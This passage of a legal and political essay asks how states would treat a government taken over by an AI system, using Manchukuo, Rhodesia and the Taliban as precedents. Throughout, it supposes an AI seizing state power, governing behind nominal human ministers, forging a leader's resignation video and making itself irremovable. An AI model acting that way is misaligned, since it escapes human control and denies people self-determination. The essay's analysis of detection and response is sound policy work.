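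A foreign developer that can retrain the system remotely could have a deeper form of control, because it can change what the system tries to achieve without issuing an order. Investigators would then have no instructions to intercept, so they would need to find out who can approve changes to the system and whether the regime has ever refused one. The army that controlled Manchukuo was itself defying Tokyo. Similarly, if a company's system took over a small country against the wishes of the company's home government, the regime could still be under outside control.

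Copies of the same AI system might govern two countries. If the copies in one took instructions from the copies in the other, the first country would have an outside controller. But they might reach matching decisions only because they had the same training. Nobody would then be giving orders across the border, and both governments would pass the existing test. Britain and Hanover shared a king from 1714 to 1837 and remained separate states, so a common ruler is not disqualifying. Other governments would still be wise to assume that the two regimes would act together in a crisis, and to negotiate with them on that basis.

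### Looking behind the ministers

If a government were only nominally human, foreign states would first have to find out that an AI system was in charge. An easy way to start is to keep a record of whose statements come true, as Manchuria shows. On 28 September 1931 Japan's delegate told the League that his country's troops were withdrawing and that there would never be any question of a military occupation. Ten days later the army bombed the city of Chinchow, and by February it held Harbin. Lytton later counted six occasions on which the army's actions had contradicted the delegate's assurances. Anyone who kept such a record could have worked out that the diplomats in Geneva were not in charge.

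Embassies could do the same with an AI-controlled regime by recording what ministers promise in person, particularly on questions they had no time to prepare for, and checking how often the state does something else. If the state constantly contradicts its ministers, or they can never commit to anything until they have left the room, somebody or something else is probably deciding. A serious weakness of this method is that a capable AI system could keep every promise its ministers made, since consistency would be in its interest, and the record would then look like that of a well-run human government.

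Canada's treatment of wartime France suggests looking for decisions that make sense only for the hidden controller. Canada still recognised Marshal Pétain's government at Vichy after the German occupation of 1940. When Vichy ordered its forces to resist the Allied troops trying to liberate France, Canada concluded that Vichy had become a German puppet and withdrew recognition. A comparable sign of AI control might be a poor country's cabinet cutting hospital spending to buy computing power it had no evident use for. One such decision could be a mistake or a case of corruption, but a series of them that all favoured the AI system over the ministers' own voters and careers would be much harder to explain that way.

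None of this would be easy to prove. Pavlopoulos says that lawyers presume a constitutional government to be independent, and that anyone who disagrees faces a "formidable burden of proof". Lytton's commissioners could travel through Manchuria and interview people, whereas an AI-controlled regime might refuse entry or choose the witnesses. Proof that a domestic AI system was directing the ministers would help states decide how far to trust the government, but would not on its own give them a legal ground for refusing recognition.

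### Who would qualify today

According to Pavlopoulos, when a regime in control of a country faces a rival with a constitutional title, the law now prefers the rival, so Taft's award no longer settles such disputes. The rival must maintain its claim and be free of foreign control, but it need not have ever controlled the country. Effective control matters only when no claimant meets these conditions. No claimant has to be willing to obey international law.

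He points to Haiti between 1991 and 1994, where states kept treating the ousted constitutional government as the lawful one, and to The Gambia, where they accepted Adama Barrow after the 2016 election although his rival still controlled the country. On this view, Tinoco's case might well be decided differently today if González had kept up his claim from exile.

Applied to an AI-controlled regime, the two tests would give roughly these results:

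| How the AI system came to govern | Taft's test | Pavlopoulos's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament lawfully handed it power | It is the government if it runs the country | It is the government, even if it later loses control |
| It seized power, and ousted ministers still claim office from abroad | It is the government once it is established and has no rival at home | The ousted ministers are the government |
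| It seized power, and no constitutional claimant remains | It is the government if it runs the country | It is the government if it runs the country |
| A foreign state directs it | It is not the government | It is not the government |

The second row would give ministers who had fled an AI takeover a strong reason to remain formally in office and to keep the old constitution. Myanmar's National Unity Government, the generals' rival, claims power under a new interim charter, so Pavlopoulos does not count it as a constitutional claimant. A head of government who resigns also ordinarily ends the government's claim, though it is unclear whether a resignation under duress counts. In Honduras in 2009, parliament accepted a resignation letter of disputed authenticity, but other states continued to treat Manuel Zelaya as president. An AI system that could forge a convincing video of a president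 resigning would make such disputes more likely, so foreign ministries would need some way to reach the president directly.

Pavlopoulos admits that practice was inconsistent in the early 1990s, but he finds no clear example since the middle of that decade against the rule that lawful claimants win. Egypt seems hard to reconcile with this. He lists its 2013 change of government as a successful unconstitutional one, yet most states dealt with the army's new government because Egypt was too important to ignore, even though the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, still insisted from detention that he held office. A large economy or a nuclear power under AI control would be at least as important, so its exiled ministers could not count on the treatment that Haiti's received.

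### One decision for everyone

In *Recognition Rules* (2025), Cole, Hachem and Hathaway argue that inconsistent recognition, such as Venezuela's rival presidents received, threatens international law. They would give the UN Credentials Committee, acting through the General Assembly, the power to determine who governs a state for all matters that directly involve international law. They attach seven rights and duties to recognition, including the right to consent to foreign military intervention and the duty to uphold human rights law.

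A government's right to consent to foreign troops makes a common decision on recognition valuable after an AI takeover. If some states recognised the regime and others the exiled ministers, each claimant could invite its friends to send troops, and both forces would claim a lawful invitation. A single decision would rule that out. It would also stop the regime from buying recognition one state at a time with cheap technology or medicine.

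But a mistake would then bind everyone. The committee mainly examines delegates' papers, and a nominal human government's papers would be in order. The committee would have little reason to look further unless a rival delegation appeared or a member state objected. An AI-controlled regime with much to offer could also lobby for votes in the Assembly as effectively as in individual capitals.

The committee would also have to act quickly. The League took seventeen months to reach its verdict on Manchuria, by which time Japan had occupied all of it. The committee would therefore need something like Lytton's commission, with technical staff who could examine the system and its links abroad, that it could send before the regime was fully in control. It would also need a provisional answer for the months before its verdict, when aid agencies and banks would already be asking whose signature to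 accept.

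## Rhodesia: refusing recognition together

The United Nations rejected Rhodesia's declaration of independence within a day, much faster than the League of Nations had rejected Manchukuo. Ian Smith, prime minister of the British colony of Southern Rhodesia, made the declaration on 11 November 1965 because Britain would not grant independence while about 220,000 whites ruled some 4 million Africans. His government ran the courts, the army and the tax system, and would easily have passed Taft's test of effective control. Yet no state recognised it in the next fourteen years, not even South Africa or Portugal, which kept it supplied.

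Other states objected that the Rhodesian regime denied most of its population self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political status and government. An AI-controlled regime might deny it to everyone in the country. Rhodesia is therefore a useful precedent for what a joint refusal can achieve, although Smith wanted recognition of a new state and most AI-controlled regimes would govern an existing one.

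### The Security Council's measures

African governments wanted Britain to send troops. According to Cervenka (1971), the Organization of African Unity gave Britain until 15 December 1965 to crush the rebellion. If Britain failed to do so, the organization's members were to break off diplomatic relations. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, chose sanctions instead and expected the regime to collapse in "weeks rather than months". Mlambo (2005), in *Prelude to the 1979 Lancaster House Constitutional Conference on Rhodesia*, suggests that Britain may have feared its soldiers would refuse to fire on kin, since some 58,000 white Rhodesians were British-born.

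The Security Council increased the pressure in stages:

- **12 November 1965.** In Resolution 216 the Council called on all states not to recognise or assist the regime. Ten members voted in favour and France abstained.
- **20 November 1965.** In the UN Security Council's *Resolution 217 (1965)*, members declared that the proclamation of independence had "no legal validity" and asked states to do their utmost to break economic relations, including trade in oil. The vote was the same.
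- **9 April 1966.** In *Security Council resolution 221 (1966)* the Council called on Britain to stop tankers from taking Rhodesia's oil to Beira in Mozambique, by force if necessary. Ten voted in favour and five abstained.
- **16 December 1966.** In *Security Council resolution 232 (1966)* the Council imposed the first mandatory sanctions in the UN's history. It banned purchases of Rhodesian tobacco, chrome, sugar, copper and several other goods, and the supply of arms, aircraft, vehicles and oil. Eleven voted in favour and four abstained.
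- **29 May 1968.** In *Security Council resolution 253 (1968)* the Council unanimously extended the ban to almost all trade, investment and air travel. It exempted medical supplies, school equipment, news material and, in special humanitarian circumstances, food.
- **18 March 1970.** After Smith proclaimed a republic, the Council turned its request not to recognise the regime into an obligation. In *Resolution 277 (1970)* it also ordered members to cut all diplomatic, consular, trade and military relations. Fourteen voted in favour and Spain abstained.

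Britain supported these measures within limits. The day after the 1968 vote, a minister told the House of Commons that Britain could not contemplate using force and was not prepared for an economic confrontation with South Africa (Hansard, 1968). This left Rhodesia's most important supply route open.

### How Rhodesia kept trading

Wilson had reason to expect sanctions to work quickly. Mlambo writes that exports made up about 40% of Rhodesia's national income, tobacco made up about 30% of exports, and nearly half of all exports went to Britain and Zambia. But Britain had threatened sanctions as early as October 1964, and Smith's government declared independence only after it had sold the year's tobacco crop, stockpiled petrol and other goods, and moved more than half its foreign reserves out of Britain's reach. It then stopped repaying more than £160 million of loans that Britain had guaranteed.

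South Africa and Portuguese-ruled Mozambique never joined the sanctions, and traders sold Rhodesian goods abroad under South African or Mozambican labels. Oil reached Rhodesia through a chain of companies. A Shell BP refinery in Durban supplied the group's South African company, which sold to independent dealers. These dealers sold to a Rhodesian purchasing agency, which sold to Shell BP's company in Rhodesia. The Royal Navy watched the port of Beira, so tankers used another port in Mozambique. Zambia's president denounced Smith but had to keep sending copper over Rhodesian railways.

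Many states that claimed to comply with the sanctions also traded with the regime. In *Security Council resolution 288 (1970)*, the Council complained about states that broke the sanctions. The Soviet Union bought chrome through Mozambique, and from 1972 American law openly allowed chrome imports. British prosecutors brought cases against 34 British companies between 1965 and 1978.

The economy suffered at first and then recovered. Exports fell by 39% in 1966, and by 1968 were worth little more than half their 1965 value. Tobacco production fell from 110 million kilograms to 60 million within four years. Farmers switched to wheat, cotton and beef, and Rhodesian firms began making goods the country had previously imported. The economy grew by an average of 8% a year from 1967 to 1974. By the early 1970s many observers thought sanctions had failed.

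But the new factories needed foreign machinery and spare parts, and in the mid-1970s the old machines were wearing out. Real output fell by more than 12% between 1975 and 1978, and real income per head fell by about 20%.

An AI-controlled regime that expected sanctions would prepare for them too, probably more thoroughly than Smith did. Computer hardware would be its equivalent of Rhodesia's ageing machinery. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so a chip embargo might be harder to evade than an oil embargo. But a single friendly country could undermine the embargo by buying chips for the regime or renting it space in a data centre.

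### Negotiating without recognising

Britain negotiated with Smith throughout. Wilson met him aboard HMS *Tiger* in December 1966 and HMS *Fearless* in October 1968. When Smith's cabinet rejected the *Tiger* terms, Britain asked the Security Council for mandatory sanctions, which the Council imposed within two weeks. In November 1971 the British Foreign Secretary, Alec Douglas-Home, signed a settlement with Smith that would have brought majority rule very slowly.

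Britain insisted that any settlement be acceptable to the people of Rhodesia as a whole, and the Security Council had set the same condition in 1968. A commission under Lord Pearce, a British judge, toured the country in early 1972 and found that most Africans rejected the terms of the agreement, so Britain dropped it.

None of this amounted to recognition, because Britain always treated Rhodesia as a colony in revolt and said so publicly. In 1965 the Council had told states to have no "diplomatic or other relations" with the regime. But it also held Britain responsible for ending the rebellion, which Britain could hardly do peacefully without talking to the rebels.

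States facing an AI-controlled regime could copy this arrangement by naming one government or a UN envoy to negotiate for all of them. Governments not involved in the talks could then refuse official contact and still have a way to reach the regime in a crisis. But Britain had its role because it was the colonial power, and no state would have that status in an independent country taken over by an AI system. States would have to agree on a negotiator, and the regime would have to accept their choice.

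Pearce's method would also be harder to repeat. In 1972, Africans could, at some risk, tell visiting commissioners what they thought of Smith's offer, but people under an AI system's constant surveillance might not dare to.

### What brought the regime to terms

By 1979 Rhodesia was under pressure from sanctions, a guerrilla war and the loss of its main ally. Mlambo concludes that sanctions contributed significantly to the settlement but were not its only or most important cause. The timing supports him. In the four years after the Council banned nearly all trade, Rhodesia's economy grew, its allies were dependable and there was little fighting. Its position worsened from December 1972, when the two main African nationalist movements, ZANU and ZAPU, intensified their war. Mozambique's independence in 1975 then gave ZANU's guerrillas a long eastern border to cross.

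The war used up people and money faster than the regime could replace them. Defence-related spending rose from 25% of the budget in 1975 to 40% in 1978. White men aged 18 to 38 had to spend up to half of each year on operations. Net white migration went from a gain of almost 9,000 in 1972 to a loss of nearly 14,000 in 1978. By 1979 more than 90% of the country was under martial law, and an army briefing described a "sure-lose situation" in which guerrillas outnumbered trained troops by more than three to one. The war killed about 30,000 people.

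South Africa's change of policy probably had the most influence on when Smith gave way. After Arab states embargoed oil to South Africa, it cut its deliveries to Rhodesia, which had to ration petrol again in 1974. South Africa later restricted supplies to make Smith negotiate with African leaders, and Mlambo says this was finally decisive. The United States also stopped buying Rhodesian chrome in 1977.

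Estimates of the damage from sanctions differ widely. Eddie Cross, a Rhodesian agricultural economist, calculated that income per head in 1979 would have been 42% higher without them. The economists Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott put the cost at only $130 million a year, little more than the $100 million a year that sanctions cost neighbouring Zambia and Mozambique. The effects of sanctions are difficult to separate from those of the war and the rise in oil prices, which also did damage in those years. But sanctions clearly made the war harder for Rhodesia to fight, because its army lacked helicopters, modern aircraft and the foreign currency to buy ammunition.

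Smith later said he accepted talks because the guerrillas were winning support and because Western governments would not recognise Rhodesia for fear of antagonising African states. His memoirs are not a neutral source, but the second reason suggests that refusing recognition had an effect of its own, since he could not get the legal status he wanted however long he held out.

In August 1979 Commonwealth leaders called for a conference, and the parties reached agreement at Lancaster House in London that December. Britain resumed control of the territory for a transitional period, with a ceasefire and new elections. In *Resolution 460 (1979)*, adopted on 21 December, the Council called on members to end sanctions.

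Much of this pressure would be weaker against an AI-controlled regime. Rhodesia depended on its white citizens as soldiers, engineers and taxpayers, and they could emigrate. A regime with automated weapons and administration might need far fewer people and might not mind if its critics left.

The usual theory of sanctions, which Mlambo takes from the peace researcher Johan Galtung, is that falling incomes turn people against their rulers until the rulers give way. An AI system that does not need popular support could ignore that discontent. Broad trade bans would then mainly hurt people who had no influence over the regime, a problem that sanctions on Afghanistan have also raised. Restrictions on chips, power equipment and foreign computing would target the AI system more directly.

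### The duty not to recognise

UN members had to refuse Rhodesia recognition because the Security Council ordered them to. The Council could do the same with an AI-controlled regime if it found a threat to international peace, but any of its five permanent members could veto the order.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, later set out a duty to refuse recognition that applies without a vote. Under Article 41 of its *Articles on State Responsibility* (2001), no state may recognise as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, or help to maintain it. A peremptory norm is a rule that no agreement between states can set aside, such as the ban on aggression. Under Article 40, a breach is serious if the responsible state's failure to comply is gross or systematic. The Commission included self-determination in a list of peremptory norms in 2022.

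Article 41 would apply to an AI-controlled regime only if a *state* had broken such a norm. D'Aspremont (2015), in *The Pipe Dream of Constraining Recognition Through Democracy*, argues that a coup cannot meet this condition unless a foreign state is responsible. People who overthrow a government, even generals, are repudiating the existing order, so they are not acting on the state's behalf. On his reasoning, an AI system's seizure of power would not in itself breach international law.

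Once the AI system governed, however, its acts would be the state's acts, and if it permanently barred the population from political decisions, lawyers could argue that the state was denying self-determination. Even then, Article 41 might not require other states to refuse to recognise the government. D'Aspremont points out that the link between recognising a government and accepting an unlawful situation as lawful is fairly loose. A state could deal with the regime as the country's government while refusing to accept, for instance, a decree permanently abolishing elections.

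He also agrees with the lawyer Erika de Wet that states have no general duty to refuse recognition to undemocratic governments. He once thought that such a duty had emerged after the Cold War, but he changed his mind because of later state practice. Anyone who claims that the law already forbids recognition of an AI-controlled regime therefore has to show how that regime differs from an ordinary dictatorship.

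### Births, marriages and divorces

In Resolution 277 the Council asked members not to recognise the acts of Rhodesian officials in any way, even by judicial notice, which is a court's acceptance of a fact without proof. In *Adams v Adams* (1971) an English judge refused to recognise a Rhodesian divorce because the judge who granted it had taken office under Smith's regime, so the couple were still married under English law.

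The International Court of Justice took a more humane approach in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. South Africa had continued to govern Namibia after the UN ended its mandate there, and the Court held that other states had to treat its presence as illegal. But the Court also said that non-recognition should not deprive Namibians of the advantages of international cooperation. It held South Africa's official acts invalid, except for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, whose effects other states could not ignore without harming the inhabitants.

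Lord Denning, a senior English judge, took a similar approach in 1978. In a passage that Islam quotes, he said English courts could recognise the everyday laws of an unrecognised body in effective control, including those on marriages, divorces and leases.

Under AI control, the exception would have to cover more than civil registers, because the same system might also license doctors, certify medicines as safe and issue school diplomas. Foreign authorities could apply the Court's test by considering who would suffer if they ignored each act. Refusing to accept a nurse's qualifications would harm the nurse, whereas refusing to accept the sale of confiscated houses would mostly harm the regime and its buyers. Passports are a less clear case, because travellers need them but the regime keeps the fees.

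### Would rule by an AI deny self-determination?

States have used self-determination mainly against colonial rule, foreign occupation and governments that exclude people by race. A 1970 General Assembly declaration refers to a government representing the whole people "without distinction as to race, creed or colour". An AI system that ran on domestic servers and excluded every human equally would not clearly fit any of these categories.

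Zimbabwe's later history supports this narrow reading. Robert Mugabe won the election that followed Lancaster House and stayed in power, often through violent and unfair elections, until the army removed him in 2017. Western governments imposed sanctions on him and his allies but still treated his government as Zimbabwe's.

The wider reading starts from the two UN human rights covenants of 1966, which say that all peoples freely determine their political status. Under a dictatorship, some of the people still hold power and others may eventually replace them, whereas under an AI-controlled regime no one in the country would hold power, and perhaps no one ever could again. The Council objected to a political system in Rhodesia that excluded most people because of their race, and an AI-controlled regime would exclude everyone because they were human.

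The wider reading fits the purpose of the right better, but the narrow one is closer to what states have done. A government could make a serious legal argument for refusing recognition on this ground, though it could not claim that the law was settled.

### Would a popular vote change the answer?

Smith tried to answer the objection with an election. In March 1978 he reached an "internal settlement" with African leaders who were not fighting him, including Bishop Abel Muzorewa. Black Rhodesians would get the vote, but whites would keep 28 of the 100 seats in parliament and much of their control over the army, police and civil service.

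The Council rejected the plan in *Security Council resolution 423 (1978)*. It said that free elections under UN supervision could take place only after the regime had ended and its military and police forces had been replaced. In *Security Council resolution 445 (1979)*, it declared in advance that any election held under the regime would be void and urged states not to send observers. Britain, France and the United States abstained on both resolutions. Muzorewa's party won a majority in April 1979, but no state recognised his government.

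In a second election ten months later, with a British governor in charge and the guerrillas' parties taking part, Muzorewa's party won only three of the 80 seats open to black voters. Intimidation, particularly by ZANU's supporters, affected this election too, but the collapse in Muzorewa's vote suggests that the first result was a poor guide to what people wanted when they had a full choice.

A referendum would deserve even less weight if an AI system organised it while controlling the army, the news and the vote count. The Council's 1978 conditions suggest a better procedure, in which the system hands control of the security forces and the voting machinery to an independent authority before the vote. Following the Council's call not to send observers would probably be a mistake with an AI-controlled regime, since outsiders would have few other chances to see how it worked.

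A free vote held before the system took power would be much harder to dismiss. If citizens understood the proposal and chose it over real alternatives, the handover would be an exercise of self-determination. But some of them would later change their minds, and others, who were children at the time, would never have had a vote. The Council repeatedly called self-determination an "inalienable" right, and a people cannot give away an inalienable right in a single referendum. Consent would have to be renewable, and people would have to be able to refuse it each time. But a system that people could really vote out would be under human control, at least whenever a vote was held.

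### Buchanan and Rawls

Even if the law permits recognition, a state must still decide whether it should grant it. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues in *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004) that recognition should depend on minimal justice. A government must protect the basic human rights of the people it rules, by means that respect those rights, and must not commit serious injustices abroad. Where democratic institutions are possible, he also requires minimal democracy, because people are moral equals and nobody has a natural right to rule the rest. Recognition gives a regime real powers, so states that recognise an unjust regime share responsibility for what follows.

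John Rawls was more accommodating, arguing in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that liberal democracies should accept "decent" peoples as equal members of international society even if they are not democratic. A decent people is peaceful and secures basic human rights. Its officials sincerely believe its laws serve the common good, and they consult representatives of the main groups in society and give serious answers to dissent. Rawls thought refusing such peoples respect would insult them and discourage them from reforming in their own way.

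Suppose an AI system runs excellent hospitals and honest courts, tortures nobody and threatens no neighbour, but the population cannot remove it. On Buchanan's view, it is still illegitimate if the country is capable of democracy. The regime's defenders could reply that his argument from equality concerns some people ruling over others, and that under this regime no human is above any other. That answers only part of the argument, because every citizen would still be subject to a power that none of them could hold to account.

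Rawls's answer depends on whether the AI system consults the people it governs. If it did, and sometimes changed course because of what they said, it might count as decent, since he does not require that citizens be able to dismiss their rulers. It would be hard to establish that an AI system sincerely believed in the common good, but outsiders could check whether objections ever changed its decisions. If it consulted no one, it would resemble what Rawls calls a benevolent absolutism, which respects human rights but gives its people no meaningful role in politics. He thought such a society kept its right to defend itself but was not a member in good standing of the Society of Peoples.

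Even on Rawls's terms, the fact that the system cannot be removed counts against recognising it. Rawls defended toleration partly because decent societies could reform themselves, and this society could change only if the AI system agreed. The same fact matters to anyone who cares only about good government, because a system that governs well now might govern badly after an update or when circumstances change, and citizens could do nothing about it.

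Buchanan therefore has the better argument about formal recognition, but his standard is awkward for states that already recognise absolute monarchies and military juntas with worse human rights records. They would have to explain that AI rule is different because it is permanent. Rawls gives a good reason not to attack a peaceful AI-controlled regime, and his category of benevolent absolutism would let states trade and make agreements with it without granting it full standing. States could also offer recognition in return for an externally tested way of removing the AI, though a regime that already had all the trade it wanted might see little reason to accept.

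## Afghanistan since 2021: dealing with a regime without recognising it

Most states have dealt with the Taliban much as Rawls would have them deal with a benevolent absolutism, although the Taliban are far from benevolent. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021 and control all of Afghanistan, but as of November 2026 only Russia recognises their government. Yet dozens of other states run embassies in Kabul or let the Taliban staff Afghan missions abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan*. The Afghan case is good evidence of what states can gain from a regime they do not recognise, and of who suffers when they withhold money from it.

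### The wording of the Doha agreement

The United States signed an agreement with the Taliban to end their war in Doha, Qatar, on 29 February 2020, more than a year before the Taliban took power. The United States still recognised the Afghan Republic, the elected government the Taliban were fighting, but the Republic was not a party to the agreement.

Craft, the American ambassador to the UN, sent the text to the Security Council in *Letter dated 6 March 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020). The text calls the Taliban by their own name, the Islamic Emirate of Afghanistan, and adds each time that the Emirate "is not recognized by the United States as a state". The disclaimer appears in the title, throughout the clauses and even under the signature of the Taliban's negotiator.

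The disclaimer addressed statehood, but nobody doubted that Afghanistan was a state, and the Taliban claimed to be its government. In the agreement, the Taliban also promised not to issue visas or passports to people who threatened American security, and normally only a government issues those. A state that signed an agreement with an AI-controlled regime could include a similar disclaimer, but it should say that it does not recognise the regime as a *government*.

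Before signing, the Americans asked the Taliban to reduce violence for a week. Attacks fell considerably, which was good evidence that the Taliban's negotiators in Doha could command the fighters in Afghanistan. Foreign negotiators could ask an AI-controlled regime for a similar trial, such as pulling troops back from a border for a week, to check that the ministers they were meeting had the power to keep their promises.

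The trial showed much less about whether the Taliban would keep long-term promises. The United States agreed to withdraw all its forces within 14 months. In return, the Taliban agreed to start talks with other Afghans and to stop al-Qaeda and similar groups from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies. Washington lost its main leverage once the troops had left, but the promise about al-Qaeda had no end date, and the published text provided for no inspectors. In July 2022 an American drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in a house in central Kabul. In its *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2025), the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR) says that the Taliban failed to meet their political, military and counterterrorism commitments.

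### Embassies, envoys and the UN seat

Russia took the Taliban off its list of terrorist organisations in April 2025 and recognised their government on 3 July. TRT World's *Russia recognises Taliban rule* attributes the decision partly to Moscow's wish for influence after the American withdrawal and partly to its fear of Islamic State's regional branch, which had attacked a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024.

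Several other states have exchanged ambassadors with the Taliban without recognising them. IANS's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia* (2026) gives these dates:

| State | Recognises the Taliban government | Accepted a Taliban ambassador | Its own ambassador presented credentials in Kabul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes | January 2026 | Ambassador already in post |
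| China | No | January 2024 | September 2023 |
| United Arab Emirates | No | August 2024 | November 2025 |
| Uzbekistan | No | October 2024 | November 2024 |
| Qatar | No | No | December 2025 |
| Belarus | No | No | November 2026 |

India keeps a mission in Kabul. Norway and Nicaragua have ambassadors to Afghanistan who live elsewhere, and the United States and Spain run their Afghan embassies from Doha, according to Prokerala's *Diplomatic outreach to Taliban grows, but global recognition remains elusive* (2026).

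Germany has let in Taliban diplomats while insisting that this is technical cooperation. Rahmati's *Taliban Appoint Four More Diplomats to Germany* (2026) reported in November that four more were seeking visas for the Afghan missions in Berlin and Bonn. Ariana News' *Germany reportedly approves visas for four new Afghan diplomats* (2026) said that Germany had reportedly granted the visas.

The legal scholar Seyfullah Hasar thinks states can draw this distinction. In *Recognition of Governments and the Prohibition of Intervention* (2025), he notes that some states have signed agreements and opened formal diplomatic relations with the Taliban while saying that they "do not politically recognize" them. In his view, these states are expressing disapproval without changing the Taliban's legal position as the government. A state that wanted to deny an AI-controlled regime that legal position would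 therefore need to say so explicitly.

Naseer Ahmad Faiq, a diplomat appointed by the old Republic, still holds Afghanistan's UN seat because the Credentials Committee keeps postponing its decision on who should have it. The UN also refused the Taliban the seat when they first ruled, from 1996, but the government they had ousted was then still fighting in the north, whereas the Republic now holds no territory. Postponement has let the committee avoid choosing between the Taliban and the Republic, but it has not given Afghans much of a voice at the UN. In September 2026, no one spoke for Afghanistan in the General Assembly's annual debate for the sixth year running, according to Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year*.

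The UN mission in Kabul coordinates aid, monitors human rights and talks to the Taliban as the "de facto authorities". The UN also convened a series of international meetings in Doha. The Taliban stayed away from the one in February 2024, after setting conditions that would have excluded other Afghans. They attended that June, but the UN left Afghan women and civil society groups out of the main sessions, although their rights were most in dispute, and met them separately afterwards.

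### Frozen reserves and aid that bypasses ministries

Afghanistan was unusually dependent on foreign grants, which had been worth 45% of its national income and had paid for 75% of public spending, according to the World Bank's *South Asia Economic Focus*. When the Taliban took over, most of the grants stopped, and the central bank lost access to about $9 billion in reserves abroad. The World Bank found that the central bank could no longer manage the payment system or have new banknotes printed, and the shortage of cash helped set off a banking crisis.

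The economy shrank by about 20% in 2021, according to the World Bank's *Afghanistan's Economy Faces Critical Challenges as It Adjusts to New Realities* (2022). Incomes per head probably fell by about a third in the last months of that year, and the World Bank's *Urgent Action Required to Stabilize Afghanistan's Economy* (2022) attributes the fall to the loss of grants and reserves, the disruption to banking and a collapse in investors' confidence.

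Donors then looked for ways to help Afghans without financing their rulers. In December 2021 the Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its sanctions, and the US Treasury issued licences that let charities and banks operate. UN agencies and charities paid for food and clinics directly, and the UN shipped in dollars as cash. In 2022 the United States moved $3.5 billion of the reserves to a fund in Switzerland that the Taliban do not control.

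The United States disbursed more than $3.83 billion in aid between the takeover and the final report of its inspector general, SIGAR, as DeCamp notes in *US Watchdog Rips Failed Nation-Building Effort in Afghanistan in Its Final Report*. The regime still captured some of the benefit by collecting taxes and levies on deliveries. In April 2025 Washington ended even emergency food aid to "mitigate Taliban interference". But closing the programmes also gave the Taliban an opportunity to seize goods. SIGAR reports that they raided one aid organisation in Kabul twice that May and took $42,000 worth of goods, including two armoured vehicles meant for another charity.

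Humanitarian aid from all countries fell from $3.27 billion in 2022 to $994.8 million in 2025, according to the Lead Inspector General's *OES in Brief* (2026). More than 440 clinics closed or cut services because of lost funding, and the share of Afghans who could not get healthcare rose from 16% to 23% in a year. UNDP's *Record population returns, drought and aid cuts push Afghanistan further into crisis* (2026) found that about 28 million people, three in four, could not meet their basic needs. Drought and the return of millions of Afghans from abroad contributed to this. The World Bank's *Afghanistan's Economy Shows Resilience but Living Standards Are Falling* (2026) estimates that the economy grew by 4.8% in 2025 while income per head fell by 5.6%. UNDP puts growth at 1.9% and the fall in income per head at 2.1%.

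Refusing recognition itself caused very little of this damage. Freezing the central bank's reserves can cost Afghan families their savings and wages, while turning away an ambassador has almost no effect on them.

Hasar draws a similar legal line. States may withhold optional relations, such as exchanging diplomats or signing treaties. But a state that uses non-recognition to deny another state its own property is probably intervening unlawfully in that state's affairs, and he thinks this applies to the states that froze Afghanistan's reserves. His argument assumes that a body with effective control of a state is its government. Pavlopoulos instead prefers a claimant with a constitutional title. On that view, other states might lawfully keep reserves from an AI-controlled regime if an ousted human government still claimed them. If no such claimant remained, Hasar's objection would apply in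 full.

### What engagement has bought

States that dealt with the Taliban mostly got things they wanted for themselves. Central Asian governments are gaining trade routes to the sea. In June 2026 a Taliban delegation went to Brussels to discuss the return of failed asylum-seekers with 15 EU countries, and Germany has resumed deportations. The United States got an American detainee released in September 2025.

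The security results are mixed. The Lead Inspector General reported that in the second half of 2025 al-Qaeda ran training camps in Afghanistan but was not rebuilding its ability to attack. Islamic State's branch there still hoped to strike the West. Attacks by the Pakistani Taliban, a separate group from the Afghan Taliban, led Pakistan to bomb Afghan territory.

Engagement has achieved almost nothing on women's rights. Girls must leave school at 12, nearly 100 edicts restrict women's work, education and movement, and the Taliban bar Afghan women from UN premises. In 2025 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for the Taliban's supreme leader and chief justice over the persecution of women and girls. Khaleej Times' *Five years after return, Afghan Taliban builds diplomacy despite lack of recognition* (2026) says nobody expects the policy to change.

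Aaron Zelin, who has compiled data on Taliban diplomatic meetings, argues in The Washington Institute's *Five Years of Taliban Diplomacy* (2026) that the Taliban have won recognition, ambassadors and trade deals without giving up anything significant on women or al-Qaeda. He finds that their most frequent partners are the least likely to raise such issues. The West's share of their diplomatic activity fell from about a sixth to a twentieth. The last five years are therefore a poor test of whether a united group of states could have traded recognition for girls' schooling, because the governments that cared most about women's rights were offering less and less contact while others asked for nothing in return.

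### For and against engagement

The main argument for engagement is that isolation harms the population. Afghans did not elect the Taliban and cannot vote them out, so the people who lost their clinics could not bring about the change donors wanted. Engagement also gives outsiders information. The United States has no diplomats or soldiers in Afghanistan, so it has to learn about al-Qaeda's camps from a distance or from others. Erica Gaston of the United Nations University, who worked on a review of Afghan policy the Security Council requested, told AFP that countries in the region saw engagement as "inevitable", because they had to live next to whoever ruled.

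Opponents reply that each step soon becomes normal. Zelin describes a shift from meetings to permanent arrangements, such as consulates, joint commissions and trade councils, which are far harder to reverse. A state that accepts an ambassador without getting a concession loses something to bargain with and makes it easier for the next state to do the same.

The fear that contact slides into recognition looks exaggerated, since five years of contact have produced one formal recognition. The complaint about concessions is much stronger, but it supports asking for something in return rather than isolating the regime. Zelin himself does not recommend isolation. He wants Washington to use its remaining leverage, namely the UN seat, Treasury licences, finance for regional infrastructure and its channel through Qatar.

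How well these arguments apply to an AI-controlled regime would depend on how it treated its people. If it kept them fed and healthy, engagement would have less suffering to relieve. But outsiders would need information even more than they do in Afghanistan, because they would have to learn whether any human could still overrule the system and whether its aims were changing. A standing mission like the UN's in Kabul could report on this, though the regime would decide where its staff could go and whom they could meet.

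### Pogge and Wenar: who may sell what belongs to a country

The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that the way states usually treat effective governments rewards people for seizing power. Other states let whoever rules a country borrow in its name, which Pogge calls the international borrowing privilege, and later governments have to repay the loans. They also let the ruler sell the country's oil or minerals and pass full ownership to the buyer, which he calls the international resource privilege.

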